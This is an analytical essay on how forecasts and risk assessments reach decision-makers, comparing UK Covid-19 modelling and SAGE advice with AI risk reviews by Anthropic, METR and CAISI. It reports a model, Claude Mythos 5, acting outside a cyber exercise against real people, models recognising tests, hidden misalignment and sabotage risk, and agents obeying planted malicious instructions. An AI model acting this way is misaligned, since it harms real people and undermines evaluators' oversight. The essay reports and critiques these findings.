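Claims about future AI capabilities can be scored in a similar way, though less often. In January 2026 Cotra forecast the longest 50% time horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than 15 and a 20% chance of more than 40. By March, after the result for Claude Opus 4.6, she thought her forecast was far too cautious. The November figure of 27 hours was close to her original median, though METR had changed its tasks by then. One forecast can't show whether her ranges are generally the right width, but a few dozen could.

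Most claims about risk cannot build up a track record. Suppose one evaluator puts the chance of a catastrophic AI-assisted attack at 1% a year and another puts it at 5%. The chance of ten years without an attack is about 90% if the first is right and 60% if the second is, so that outcome would do little to show who is right. Even at 5% a year, it would take about 58 years for the chance of at least one attack to reach 95%, and the models the evaluators tested would be out of use long before then.

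In 2024 Barnett and Thiergart wrote that evaluators had no track record in forecasting capabilities, and that there might be too few generations of models to establish one before a dangerous model arrived. They want regulators to require developers to publish the assumptions behind their evaluations, for example that elicitation was adequate and the tasks were realistic, and to justify them to outside experts. The UK statistics regulator asked for much the same after the slide shown on 31 October. Barnett and Thiergart would also halt development if a developer can't justify its assumptions. They say that nobody can currently justify many of them, so a strict version of this rule would stop most frontier development at once.

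## Combining expert judgements and stating confidence

A minister cannot read a dozen forecasts before every meeting, so somebody has to combine them. Modellers can do this with a formula, or a committee can do it by discussion. Either way, the combined forecast may not show that the experts disagree, and an official who doesn't know this will probably be too confident.

### Averaging two models

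Suppose two models forecast daily hospital admissions for the same week. Model A's 95% interval is 100 to 200, and Model B's is 400 to 500.

One way to combine them is to average their probabilities, a method that statisticians call the linear opinion pool. Write A(x) for the chance that Model A gives to x admissions or fewer, and B(x) for the chance that Model B gives. The pooled chance is:

P(x) = ½ × A(x) + ½ × B(x)

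This treats the two models as equally likely to be right. If both forecasts follow a bell curve, the pooled 95% interval runs from 108 to 492.

The alternative is to average the quantiles. A quantile is the value that has a given share of the probability below it, so the ends of a 95% interval are the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles. Averaging them gives:

lower end = (100 + 400) / 2 = 250

upper end = (200 + 500) / 2 = 350

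| Method | 95% interval | Chance of 250 to 350 admissions |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging probabilities | 108 to 492 | Less than 0.01% |
| Averaging quantiles | 250 to 350 | 95% |

Both models assign almost no probability to the range of 250 to 350. The averaged forecast is also as narrow as each of the originals, so readers can't tell from it that the models disagreed.

Averaging quantiles makes more sense when models differ only through random error, like two slightly inaccurate thermometers in the same room. The average is probably closer to the truth than either reading, and averaging probabilities gives a wider range than necessary. The choice hardly matters when the models nearly agree. For intervals of 100 to 200 and 120 to 220, averaging quantiles gives 110 to 210 and averaging probabilities gives 106 to 214. It matters a great deal when the models are far apart, because at least one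 of them is probably wrong about something important.

The two American hubs combined models differently. The Forecast Hub took the mean of the models' quantiles at first, and later the median. The Scenario Modeling Hub's evaluation used pooled probabilities, after trimming the extremes. A median can remove a dissenting model altogether. If a third model gives 120 to 220 in the example above, the medians of the three lower and three upper ends are 120 and 220, so Model B has no effect on the result. This helps when the outlier is a mistake, and the Forecast Hub's ensemble did outscore its individual members, but it also means the ensemble can omit a correct warning.

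Even the linear opinion pool can hide disagreement between models. An official who is told only "108 to 492" will naturally take 300 as the best guess, though neither model's central estimate is close to that. To keep the disagreement visible, modellers have to show both forecasts and explain why they differ. SPI-M-O's short-term forecasts of June 2020 did part of this by showing several models' results beside an equally weighted average.

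### SAGE's single view

SAGE combined judgements by discussion. In July 2010 Deirdre Hine, who had reviewed the UK's response to swine flu, recommended that ministers receive "a unified, rounded statement of scientific advice". SAGE's minutes were therefore consensus statements. Its secretariat drafted them and, once Vallance and Whitty had signed them off, sent them across government after each meeting.

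McLean told the inquiry that a consensus is "not the same as reaching a compromise view". In the example of the two models, a compromise would be to report 300 admissions, while an honest consensus would be that the models disagree and nobody yet knows which is right. Whitty similarly said that SAGE aimed to give a central view and, where necessary, indicate the spread of opinion around it.

Hallett finds that, in practice, the minutes left out minority opinions, some of which could have been significant. Mark Woolhouse, an Edinburgh epidemiologist who sat on SPI-M-O, complained that SAGE and its subgroups put too much emphasis on consensus. He thought a single view would give ministers too few options and steer them along one route, intentionally or not. He also said reporting what was really the majority view might have made the scientists look like victims of groupthink.

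Whitty accepted that this was a potential weakness, but pointed out that ministers had other ways to hear the range of opinion. He and Vallance tried to convey it when they briefed the prime minister, and officials from government departments could listen to the debates at SAGE. Hallett is only partly persuaded. The briefings helped those in the room or with access to a summary, and she finds it unclear whether the officials who observed SAGE felt able to challenge the minutes.

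Jonathan Van-Tam, Whitty's deputy, made the strongest case for consensus. He thought that a prime minister faced with a range of scientific opinions would inevitably ask his advisers which one to listen to. The decision would then depend on one person's view instead of a view that many experts had tested. This is a good reason not to give ministers an unsorted list of opinions, but it doesn't rule out adding a paragraph on the main dissent. Scotland's advisory group said in its written advice when it had not reached a consensus.

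Boris Johnson still heard the dissent that was left out of the minutes. On 20 September 2020 he held a "challenge" meeting with dissenting scientists, including Carl Heneghan and Sweden's state epidemiologist, Anders Tegnell. Heneghan kept talking to Johnson and his advisers until the day after the second lockdown was announced. A prime minister should be able to consult whomever he likes, but Johnson heard these views separately from the official advice, without a written assessment of the strength of the evidence on each side.

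Hallett concludes that the consensus process was effective on balance. Medley estimated that it delayed advice by two days at most, which Hallett considers worthwhile, and recording every variant of opinion would have taken much longer. For future emergencies, she wants the minutes to indicate how confident the group is, highlight the uncertainties and explain their causes. She would also like advisers to offer a range of options, which partly addresses Woolhouse's concern.

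SAGE only occasionally graded the findings in its minutes by level of confidence. Whitty told the inquiry that SAGE should have done this more thoroughly from the start.

### The climate panel's two scales

The philosopher James Nguyen has proposed that epidemic modellers borrow the system that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has refined over several reports. Bradley and Roussos also pointed to the panel's practice when they asked advisers to state their confidence in a range.

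The IPCC rates a finding on two scales, likelihood and confidence. Likelihood is a probability expressed in words with fixed meanings, so "likely" means 66% to 100% and "very unlikely" means 0% to 10%. Confidence runs from very low to very high and depends on the type, amount, quality and consistency of the evidence, and on how far the different sources agree.

The probability and confidence scales measure different things. Someone might be very confident that a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, but have very low confidence in their estimate of a 50% chance that a new variant is milder than the old one. The second estimate could change completely after a week of hospital data, so a minister might reasonably wait for that data before acting.

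In its 2013 assessment, the IPCC judged that a lasting doubling of carbon dioxide would likely warm the planet by 1.5 to 4.5°C, and had high confidence in this finding.

Nguyen is particularly interested in how the panel adjusts its confidence in the results of its models. For a scenario of very high emissions, 90% of the model results for the end of the century lay between 2.6 and 4.8°C of warming. The panel's experts knew that the models shared some biases and simplifications, so they called this range only "likely", which means a probability of at least 66% rather than 90%. This in effect quantified some of the structural uncertainty.

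Report 9 did not adjust its projections for the possibility that its simulation was wrong. It projected between 410,000 and 550,000 deaths in an unmitigated British epidemic as R0 varied from 2.0 to 2.6, but that range only shows how the simulation responds to one input. Nguyen thinks Ferguson's team should have stated its confidence in the model and widened or shifted the figures where it knew of weaknesses. More generally, he advises modellers to tell policymakers what they themselves believe, and why, as well as what their models produce.

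He is less critical of SPI-M-O's consensus statement of 16 March 2020, which drew on Report 9 and three other papers. It said that isolating cases and protecting vulnerable people were "very unlikely" to keep intensive care units from being overwhelmed, but that adding general social distancing and school closures would "likely" control the epidemic if these measures lasted long enough. The statement did not define these terms or explain how the group had reached a single view from the four papers.

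### The worry about subjectivity

Anyone with Imperial's code and inputs can reproduce its simulation results, but nobody can reproduce an expert's decision to lower a probability from 95% to 80% in the same way. The expert's values or temperament might influence that decision. An unusually anxious epidemiologist, for example, might make every projection more pessimistic.

Nguyen replies that the unadjusted numbers also depend on judgement, because modellers chose what to include in the model. Repeating an output its makers believe is inaccurate does not make it more objective in any useful sense. Statistical methods can correct a model by comparing its earlier output with events, but in March 2020 there were hardly any events to compare it with. These methods also require someone to choose the starting assumptions or each model's weight.

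He therefore wants the judgement to be open. If experts write down each adjustment and their reason for it, readers can check whether it is based on evidence or personal values. A varied group that agrees after discussion is also less vulnerable to one member's temperament, provided that members feel free to disagree and somebody records it when they do, which is what Woolhouse thought was missing.

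Nguyen's argument is philosophical, and he doesn't show that adjusted ranges would have contained more of the actual outcomes. For short-term forecasts, this would be easy to test by publishing the model's interval and the experts' interval side by side and scoring both against the outcomes.

He also considers whether confidence ratings would have weakened the call to act in March 2020. He answers that experts can give a less precise range that they are more confident in. For example, Report 9's mitigated scenario projected demand at least eight times emergency capacity. Even if the model had overstated demand fourfold, hospitals would have needed at least twice as many beds as they had. Experts could have reported "at least double our capacity, with high confidence", which is less precise than the original projection but almost as alarming.

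### How the International AI Safety Report expresses doubt

AI evaluators have no public equivalent of SPI-M-O. Averaging their conclusions with a formula would not help much, because many of the important questions have a yes-or-no answer. If one evaluator puts the chance that a model could significantly help a novice make a biological weapon at 5%, and another puts it at 60%, the average is 32.5%. That single number has no range to show the disagreement, so officials can learn of it only if somebody describes it in words.

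*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to an international consensus document. More than 30 people wrote it under Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, and over 100 experts contributed. Panel members nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations reviewed the draft, as did Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, but the writers had full discretion over the content. Like SAGE, the writers describe the evidence and do not recommend policies.

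The executive summary expresses uncertainty in ordinary language, without confidence ratings. It says, for instance, that AI progress could plausibly slow down, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically by 2030. These futures would require very different policies, and an official cannot tell from the word "plausibly" which to prepare for first. The full report adds forecasts and four scenarios developed with the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development.

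Bengio and colleagues report some disagreements better than SAGE's minutes did. On jobs, they write that some economists expect new jobs to offset the losses, while others think employment and wages could fall considerably. Readers learn what each side believes, but not how many experts hold each view or which side has better evidence.

Other judgements are harder to interpret. The summary states without qualification that current systems lack the capabilities to escape human control in a way that leaves people no clear means of regaining it. It adds that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. The second statement is a reason to be less confident in the first, but the summary doesn't say how much less. If it had used the IPCC's scales, it would have had to state whether confidence in the first was high or only medium.

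Their introduction separates risks with robust evidence, such as harms from AI-generated media, from risks where the evidence comes from modelling, laboratory studies and theory. They could have rated each finding mostly by applying this distinction.

Nguyen's advice to say what the experts believe would be harder to follow. According to the disclaimer, the text does not necessarily represent the views of Bengio or any other contributor. That is understandable with over 100 contributors, but it means nobody can tell how many of them accept a particular sentence.

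### Anthropic's chain of judgements

In AI, the company that built the model usually combines the evidence first and in the most detail. Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers several dangers, including misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low for the models it had in July.

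The argument is a chain of claims with probabilities stated in words. In one part, Anthropic gives four reasons to doubt that its models have severe, unnoticed misalignment that appears in all kinds of situations.

| Reason | How likely Anthropic considers hidden misalignment |
|---|---|
| Experience with earlier Anthropic models | Unlikely |
| Experience with deliberately adversarial training | Somewhat unlikely |
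| The training that these models actually received | Somewhat unlikely |
| Tests of these models' alignment | Unlikely |
| All four together | Very unlikely |

Four moderate reasons can reasonably add up to a strong one if they are independent. Suppose, using invented numbers, that we start with even odds that a model is misaligned, and each reason halves the odds. Four independent reasons reduce them to 1 to 16, a probability of about 6%. If the four share a weakness and together count as only two independent reasons, the odds are 1 to 4, a probability of 20%. Shared weaknesses among its component models also limited the Forecast Hub's ensemble.

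Anthropic lists among the limitations of its argument the possibility that evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is more common than the company believes. This would be a shared weakness, because it could undermine both the tests of the current models and the reassuring experience with earlier ones.

The exact probability meant by "very unlikely" matters because Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that something would prevent a catastrophe if this kind of hidden misalignment did exist.

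### METR agrees for a different reason

METR published its assessment of this argument on 20 October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's document "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They described their review as relatively lightweight, since they worked only from the internal version of the report and did not test the models again.

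The case isn't settled just because the developer and an outside reviewer both rated the risk as low, though an official might conclude that it is. To show why, we can treat the chance of a catastrophe as three probabilities multiplied together: that the model is misaligned, that it would be capable of causing a catastrophe, and that the safeguards would fail. In the invented figures below, Assessor 1 relies mainly on alignment and safeguards, and Assessor 2 relies mainly on limited capabilities, as METR did.

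| | Misaligned | Capable | Safeguards fail | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessor 1, current model | 2% | 50% | 20% | 0.2% |
| Assessor 2, current model | 20% | 2% | 50% | 0.2% |
| Assessor 1, more capable model | 2% | 80% | 20% | 0.32% |
| Assessor 2, more capable model | 20% | 80% | 50% | 8% |

The assessors give the same estimate for the current model. When a much more capable model arrives, Assessor 1's estimate barely changes, while Assessor 2's rises fortyfold. If Assessor 2 is right, an official who heard only "low" would keep relying on safeguards that fail half the time.

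The same thing has happened in several of METR's assessments of Anthropic. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low, but disagreed with part of the core argument. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) covered the danger that AI might greatly accelerate research, including research on AI. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought that those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Both judgements can be true, but they give very different impressions of how much time is left.

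METR was harsher about Anthropic's previous report, from February 2026. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the document did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated R&D was very low. Anthropic based its judgement of what the model could do mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Sixteen colleagues who use the same tools and talk to one another every day provide much less information than 16 independent experts would.

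Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute agreed on a finding from a cybersecurity exercise but disagreed about its explanation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines the exercise, which the institute ran with internet access switched on. In nine of 43 runs, Claude Mythos 5 took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the institute both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models tested, but they disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the test. The test results are the same under either explanation, but only improved training would do much to reassure people who use the newer models.

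METR's dissent and the reasons for it are in public documents. In this respect the situation is better than at SAGE, where Woolhouse's colleagues had to rely on Vallance and Whitty to pass on their dissent. But nobody in AI has the job of combining the developer's argument and the reviewer's objections into one statement for ministers.

### When the assessor is also the seller

SAGE's scientists were mostly unpaid, whereas a finding of high risk could have cost Anthropic a great deal of money.

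That makes its verdict of low risk weaker evidence, though not necessarily false. Suppose a company would report "low" in 95% of cases where the risk was low and in 60% of cases where it was high. Reading "low" should multiply our odds that the risk is low by only about 1.6 (95/60). If an assessor would also report "low" in 95% of the low-risk cases, but in only 10% of the high-risk ones, the factor would be 9.5. These percentages are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

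Anthropic does not always seem to choose the convenient answer. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary with the same name as the document it discusses, notes that the company raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" in February to "low" in August. Anthropic also published a list of weaknesses in its own argument. It included Claude's review of the assessment too, but Claude is Anthropic's own AI model, so the review is hardly independent.

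Outside review reduces the conflict of interest only if the reviewer is free to criticise. Anthropic had the right to veto METR's October review or remove any part of it. Anthropic removed nothing, and METR says its conclusions did not change. But METR had seen examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version of the risk report, and these led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Outsiders who read METR's opinion could not check it against the examples.

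The developer had even more control over the wording in the system card of Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September. METR (2026) drafted a summary of its evaluation, Anthropic could review and edit the text, and METR signed off on the final version. The evaluation was unpaid and relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks.

Evaluators' access has since improved. Akinai Kanehiro (2026), in the Japanese-language *Anthropic gives six people at METR employee-level internal access*, reports that from October six METR staff could use Anthropic's internal systems almost as freely as the company's own risk assessors, and that Anthropic could not veto publication of their risk analysis. Anthropic also gave them company hardware and workspace. Evaluators learn far more with this kind of access, but they depend on the company to continue it.

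Even under these terms, the public saw little of the evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. METR says that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. Other experts might therefore have interpreted it differently, but they could not see it.

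Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, had argued in September for the opposite approach. She thinks companies' safety claims are too vague for anyone to verify, so evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. Outsiders would still have to trust that METR was not lying, but they would not have to trust its judgement on difficult scientific questions. They could also tell which evaluators were competent and which were too friendly to the companies. Nguyen similarly wants epidemic modellers to explain every adjustment.

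Anthropic said that the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. This reason is commercially convenient, but it has some merit, because details of how a company uses AI to accelerate its research could help competitors do the same. SAGE had no such reason for withholding its minutes. As a compromise, METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know what kind of evidence is missing.

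## What is lost between the technical report and the headline

Publishing evidence helps only the people who read it. Technical reports often run to hundreds of pages, so most officials and nearly everyone else learn the findings from a summary, a press release or a news story. Whoever writes the shorter version has to decide which conditions and doubts to leave out. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that ministers had misread models, but left out too much when it summarised the best-known number in its own report.

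### The 23,000 deaths

Knock, Whittles and colleagues (2021), in *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic*, modelled the epidemic in England's seven health service regions. They fitted the model to data on deaths, hospital patients, test results and antibodies, then simulated different dates for the first lockdown. They estimated that locking down a week earlier could have cut deaths in the first wave, up to 1 July 2020, from 48,600 to 25,600 (95% interval 15,900 to 38,400).

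Subtracting 25,600 from 48,600 gives 23,000 fewer deaths. Using the ends of the interval gives a rough range of 10,200 to 32,700, so an earlier lockdown might have prevented between a fifth and two thirds of the deaths. Knock and colleagues' estimate covers only the first wave. They warned that an earlier lockdown could have led to a larger second wave unless the government also brought its autumn measures forward.

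Hallett published the Inquiry's report on 20 November 2025, and news outlets reported the figure the same day. BBC's *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths* and NDTV's *UK's Covid Lockdown Delay Led To 23,000 Excess Deaths* (2025) both attributed the deaths to the delay. The Irish Times' *UK Covid inquiry* (2025) had a more cautiously worded headline.

| Where the figure appeared | Wording |
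|---|---|
| Knock and colleagues | An earlier lockdown "could have reduced" deaths to 25,600 (15,900 to 38,400) |
| Inquiry's main text | It is "estimated" that an earlier lockdown "could have" led to 23,000 fewer deaths |
| Inquiry's Executive Summary | Modelling "has established" that deaths "would have been reduced by 48%" |
| "In Brief" summary by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry | "Modelling shows" there would have been about 23,000 fewer deaths |
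| Statement by Hallett | "The evidence suggests" that deaths "would have been reduced by 48%" |
| BBC | The delay "led to 23,000 more deaths" |
| NDTV headline | The delay "Led To 23,000 Excess Deaths" |
| The Irish Times headline | An earlier lockdown "may have saved 23,000 lives" |

The largest change came between the Inquiry's main text and its Executive Summary, where "estimated" became "established" and "could" became "would". A journalist who then wrote that the delay had "led to" 23,000 deaths was expressing no more confidence than the Inquiry had. The sentence in the Executive Summary and the passages in the two other short versions also left out the range.

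In one case, the press wrongly used "excess deaths" for the quantity in the model. The term normally means deaths from all causes above the usual number for the time of year. The BBC, however, told readers that the Inquiry did not suggest the pandemic's overall death toll would have been lower, a caveat missing from the Inquiry's own short summary.

### The regulator's two objections

Ed Humpherson, whose office had objected to the October 2020 slides, wrote to the Inquiry on 19 February 2026. His letter, *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report* (Humpherson, 2026), addressed a complaint about the sentence in the Executive Summary. He could only advise, because the Inquiry is outside his office's legal remit. He said he was not questioning the Inquiry's conclusions, including those about the timing of the lockdown.

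He first objected that "established" and "would have been reduced" overstated how certain the 48% was. He also pointed out that an interval does not cover all of a model's uncertainty.

The second objection was about what the number measured. The Executive Summary presented 23,000 as the effect of imposing the mandatory lockdown a week earlier. The Office for Statistics Regulation checked with Ferguson, who co-wrote the paper, and learned that the model had brought forward by a week both the lockdown of 23 March and the voluntary measures of 16 March, such as social distancing and household quarantine.

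An example with invented figures shows how much this can matter. Suppose infections triple each week without precautions, grow by half in a week of voluntary measures, and fall once a lockdown begins. Suppose there are 100,000 new infections a day on 16 March, and total deaths are proportional to daily infections on the day the lockdown starts.

| Timing | Daily infections when lockdown starts | Deaths prevented |
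|---|---|---|
| Voluntary measures on 16 March, lockdown on 23 March | 150,000 | – |
| Lockdown alone moved to 16 March | 100,000 | 33% |
| Both moved a week earlier | 50,000 | 67% |

Moving only the lockdown removes a week of slow growth, whereas moving both the lockdown and the voluntary measures removes a week of fast growth. The Inquiry described the second row of the table but quoted the number from the third. This mismatch affects a current political argument, because critics of lockdowns think voluntary measures might have been enough. Hallett herself considers it conceivable that earlier voluntary measures would have made the lockdown unnecessary. The published scenarios cannot settle that question, because none moved only the voluntary measures.

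Another model suggests how much the answer depends on the method. *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths* stated explicitly that it moved both sets of measures. It estimated that acting a week earlier would have led to about 34,000 fewer deaths in England by 1 June 2020, slightly above the rough range of 10,200 to 32,700. The two studies used different data and end dates, so they don't contradict each other, but a reader of the Executive Summary would not have guessed that a similar exercise could produce a figure almost 50% higher.

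### What the Inquiry conceded

The Inquiry's secretary, Ben Connah, accepted the first objection in *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*. He agreed that "established" was too definitive and blamed the effort to condense 800 pages into a short, accessible document. He said the Inquiry, which had eight more reports due, had introduced stronger checks on statistics in its summaries. He also said it would publish his letter beside the report on its website, but he did not offer to reword the summary.

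He did not accept the second objection, replying that the paper had not made clear that it accounted for the voluntary measures and that Ferguson's confirmation "does not change the position". He is right that the paper was unclear about its scenario, as Humpherson had already acknowledged, so the first loss of information came before the Inquiry had written anything. This explains the mistake, but the Executive Summary still attaches a number to the wrong policy.

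Connah also argued that the finding did not depend on one model. Hallett had accepted, from all the written and oral evidence, that the lockdown should have come a week earlier and that this would have saved many thousands of lives. For the two sets of measures together, even the low end of the model's range, about 10,000 fewer deaths, supports that wording. "Many thousands" would have been a sound summary, and nearly as damning. The wording is less well supported for the lockdown alone, because nobody has published a separate estimate for it from this model.

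### What ministers could follow

Ministers also read summaries, and often listened to them. Vallance's private evening notes contain several complaints besides the one about doubling times. Hallett quotes a May 2020 entry in which he described Boris Johnson as "clearly bamboozled" after a meeting about schools, and another in which he wrote that Johnson could remember the different types of test for only one session. In June Vallance wrote that Johnson "finds relative and absolute risk almost impossible to understand".

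A relative risk compares two chances, and an absolute risk is one of those chances on its own. A measure that halves the risk of death may reduce it from 2 in 100 to 1 in 100, or from 2 in 100,000 to 1 in 100,000. The relative change is the same, but in a population of the same size the measure prevents a thousand times as many deaths in the first case. A minister who hears only "halves the risk" cannot tell whether the measure is worth taking.

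These notes are one tired man's impressions. Vallance told the Inquiry he did not think Johnson was uniquely unable to grasp such ideas, and Helen MacNamara, then deputy cabinet secretary, said many ministers lacked confidence in their ability to understand technical material. Johnson praised Vallance and Whitty for presenting the science in a way politicians could use. Both accounts may be true, since a listener can find a briefing clear and still misremember it the next day.

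Hallett proposed the training module in basic scientific and modelling concepts to help officials read technical reports. She did so in the body of her report, outside the 19 formal recommendations that ministers had to answer. The UK Government (2026) responded to those recommendations on 25 March and said that it had passed the report's other findings to policy teams, but it did not mention the training.

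### How modellers in 13 places showed their results

Readers can be trained, but modellers can also change what they show, and many did so during the pandemic. *Visual preferences for communicating in crises* (Hadley, Rich and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 27 people (15 modellers and 12 advisers or decision-makers) who had produced or used COVID-19 modelling for national decisions in 12 countries and Hong Kong. The researchers chose the first country in each world region at random and later ones for variety, so the sample includes Uganda, Peru, Japan and the UK. The interviews lasted about an hour and took place between May 2023 and March 2024.

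Almost everyone asked for simple graphs, which advisers in New Zealand called "crayon diagrams" because somebody could have drawn them with a crayon. Everyone agreed that uncertainty was the hardest thing to convey, and sometimes the people receiving the results asked for it to be left out. Decision-makers in Hong Kong and mainland China found wide intervals confusing and wanted estimates they could act on. One interviewee thought confidence intervals were important to academics but not to policy.

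Several teams stopped drawing a central line on their forecasts because their audience focused on its exact values. New Zealand's modellers showed 10 to 15 possible epidemic curves, picked more or less at random from the range. Viewers could see that the epidemic might take different courses and that no single curve was the prediction. Australian modellers did something similar, and after some weeks policymakers could tell at a glance when a forecast was more uncertain than usual.

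South Korea's experience was the opposite. During the Delta wave, its modellers showed several estimates, and officials could not tell whether cases were going up or down. For the Omicron wave, the team switched to a single best-estimate curve. Perhaps no format works everywhere, and a team has to find out what its own audience understands from a chart.

Some Australian forecasts included a method that deserves wider use. Modellers drew a horizontal line at the number of intensive care beds occupied in an earlier wave and gave the probability that the new wave would exceed it. This retains the uncertainty and gives hospital managers the kind of number they need when deciding whether to cancel operations.

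Two of the findings fit poorly with the British evidence. Interviewees in the UK and Uganda said that policymakers understood doubling times more easily than R, since they didn't have to remember that an R of 1 separates growth from decline. Yet Vallance said Johnson "just couldn't get" doubling times. Interviewees in six countries, including the UK, said that decision-makers had understood scenarios well, whereas Hallett found that ministers confused scenarios with forecasts.

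The Inquiry's evidence on this point is stronger for Britain because it includes notes written at the time. Hadley and colleagues asked people afterwards what had seemed to work, and more than half of the interviewees were modellers judging how well others had understood them. With about two interviewees per country, one confident modeller could account for a national finding. Nobody tested whether the preferred graphs led to more accurate answers, and people can like a chart because it hides a difficulty.

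The study's most useful idea is "re-translation", in which a modeller explains a result to an adviser, who explains it to a senior official, who explains it to a minister. Only the first explanation comes from somebody who knows the model, so a chart or sentence has to stay accurate when it is explained by people who could not answer a follow-up question. The British system lengthened this chain. Ferguson says his team dealt directly with several departments in the first months, but that these contacts increasingly went through SPI-M-O's secretariat so that the whole government would use the same results.

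### "Following the science"

The public sometimes heard only that the government was "following the science", without any of the findings. Ministers used some version of the phrase at 15 of the 30 press conferences held between 17 March and 17 April 2020, according to Hallett. It left out the range of scientific opinion, the fact that the advice could change, and the economic and political reasons that ministers weighed against the advice.

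Alex Thomas, the Inquiry's expert witness on government decision-making, called the phrase "very damaging" and thought ministers had used it as a shield. Whitty thought it could be misleading, and Vallance said it had blurred the distinction between the advice and the policy. McLean noted that the press conferences made things worse, because science advisers stood beside ministers while nobody represented the other kinds of evidence. Johnson told the Inquiry he had realised by 28 February 2020 that the phrase had limits, which makes its frequent use in March and April harder to excuse.

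Jason Leitch, Scotland's national clinical director, defended the phrase as simply true. Arlene Foster, then Northern Ireland's first minister, called the idea "something of a comfort blanket for society", and frightened people may well have been more willing to stay at home if they thought experts were in charge. Hallett suggests "informed by the science" instead, although she admits it still doesn't convey the competing factors.

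Nicola Sturgeon, then Scotland's first minister, showed that a politician could manage without such a slogan. On 23 April 2020 she told viewers in only a few sentences that the decisions ahead were complex, that "the science will never be exact" and that her government would therefore have to make careful judgements.

### Publishing the advice

At first, the public could not look up which science ministers were following. Vallance told the Inquiry that SAGE's minutes had stayed private because officials had always waited until a crisis was over to publish such minutes, and because of concerns about security and ministers' need to consider options in confidence. The Cabinet Office made the final decision. Most of SAGE's participants would have preferred to publish, and Vallance now thinks the papers should have been published from the beginning.

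In spring 2020 David King, a former chief scientific adviser, set up a rival group called Independent SAGE to give its advice in public. One of its members, the psychologist Susan Michie, said the main reason was the secrecy around the official group. People who wanted to hear scientists discuss the evidence openly then had to go to a group that the government did not consult and whose name was easily confused with that of the official one.

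Whitty wanted publication to be the default but had reservations about naming participants. Some scientists suffered abuse and threats after their names became public, and he feared that the best ones might refuse to advise. This is a good reason to withhold a list of participants for a time, but it has little bearing on the minutes, which officials can publish without names.

Hallett recommends that governments routinely publish scientific, economic and social advice in an emergency, unless there is a good reason not to, such as national security, personal safety, commercial confidentiality or legal privilege. She includes economic advice because ministers had relied on it without publishing it, which made science look like the only influence on their decisions.

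The UK Government agreed with the principle but kept wide discretion over how to apply it. Its specific commitment covers SAGE's papers, which officials will "endeavour to publish as soon as practicably possible". It also reserved the right to withhold advice if sharing it could cause harm, after weighing factors such as the maturity of the advice and public opinion. Hallett's examples of good reasons for withholding advice include neither factor. Immature advice is the most uncertain kind, and in March 2020 nearly all the advice was immature. A government that waited for advice to mature before publishing it would therefore withhold its experts' doubts.

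### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek

An AI evaluation passes through similar stages. In September 2025 CAISI, the American government's testing centre, published an evaluation of three models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose models anyone can download. The evaluation compared them with four American models on 19 benchmarks. The official announcement began with a one-sentence summary of the results, then listed the main findings in more detail.

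| Subject | Detailed finding | Opening sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | The best American model was ahead on almost every benchmark, most clearly in software engineering and cybersecurity | DeepSeek lags |
| Cost | One American model achieved similar performance for 35% less on average | DeepSeek lags |
| Security | With a common trick for bypassing safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of malicious requests, against 8% for the American models | DeepSeek lags |
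| Adoption | Downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January | DeepSeek lags |

This treatment conveys the security finding well, because the gap is so large, but not the cost finding. Knowing that one American model is cheaper for the same work is useful, but a buyer still can't tell how the other three compare. The summary of adoption may be correct, since a product can grow quickly and still have fewer users than its competitors. But an official who read only the opening would have missed the growth, which was arguably the main reason to worry about the security problems.

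The announcement also included a statement by Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, whose department includes CAISI. He said that "American AI dominates" and that DeepSeek was "trailing far behind", and concluded that relying on foreign AI was dangerous and shortsighted. These remarks included none of the conditions in the middle column of the table. Lutnick also moved from a test result to a policy, much as British ministers had when they said they were following the science.

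Johnson would have struggled with another of the findings. CAISI reported that software agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely than those built on the American models to obey malicious instructions planted in their work. That could mean 60% against 5%, or 1.2% against 0.1%, and a company choosing a model would react very differently to each. The figures of 94% and 8% also differ by a factor of about 12, but they are absolute rates.

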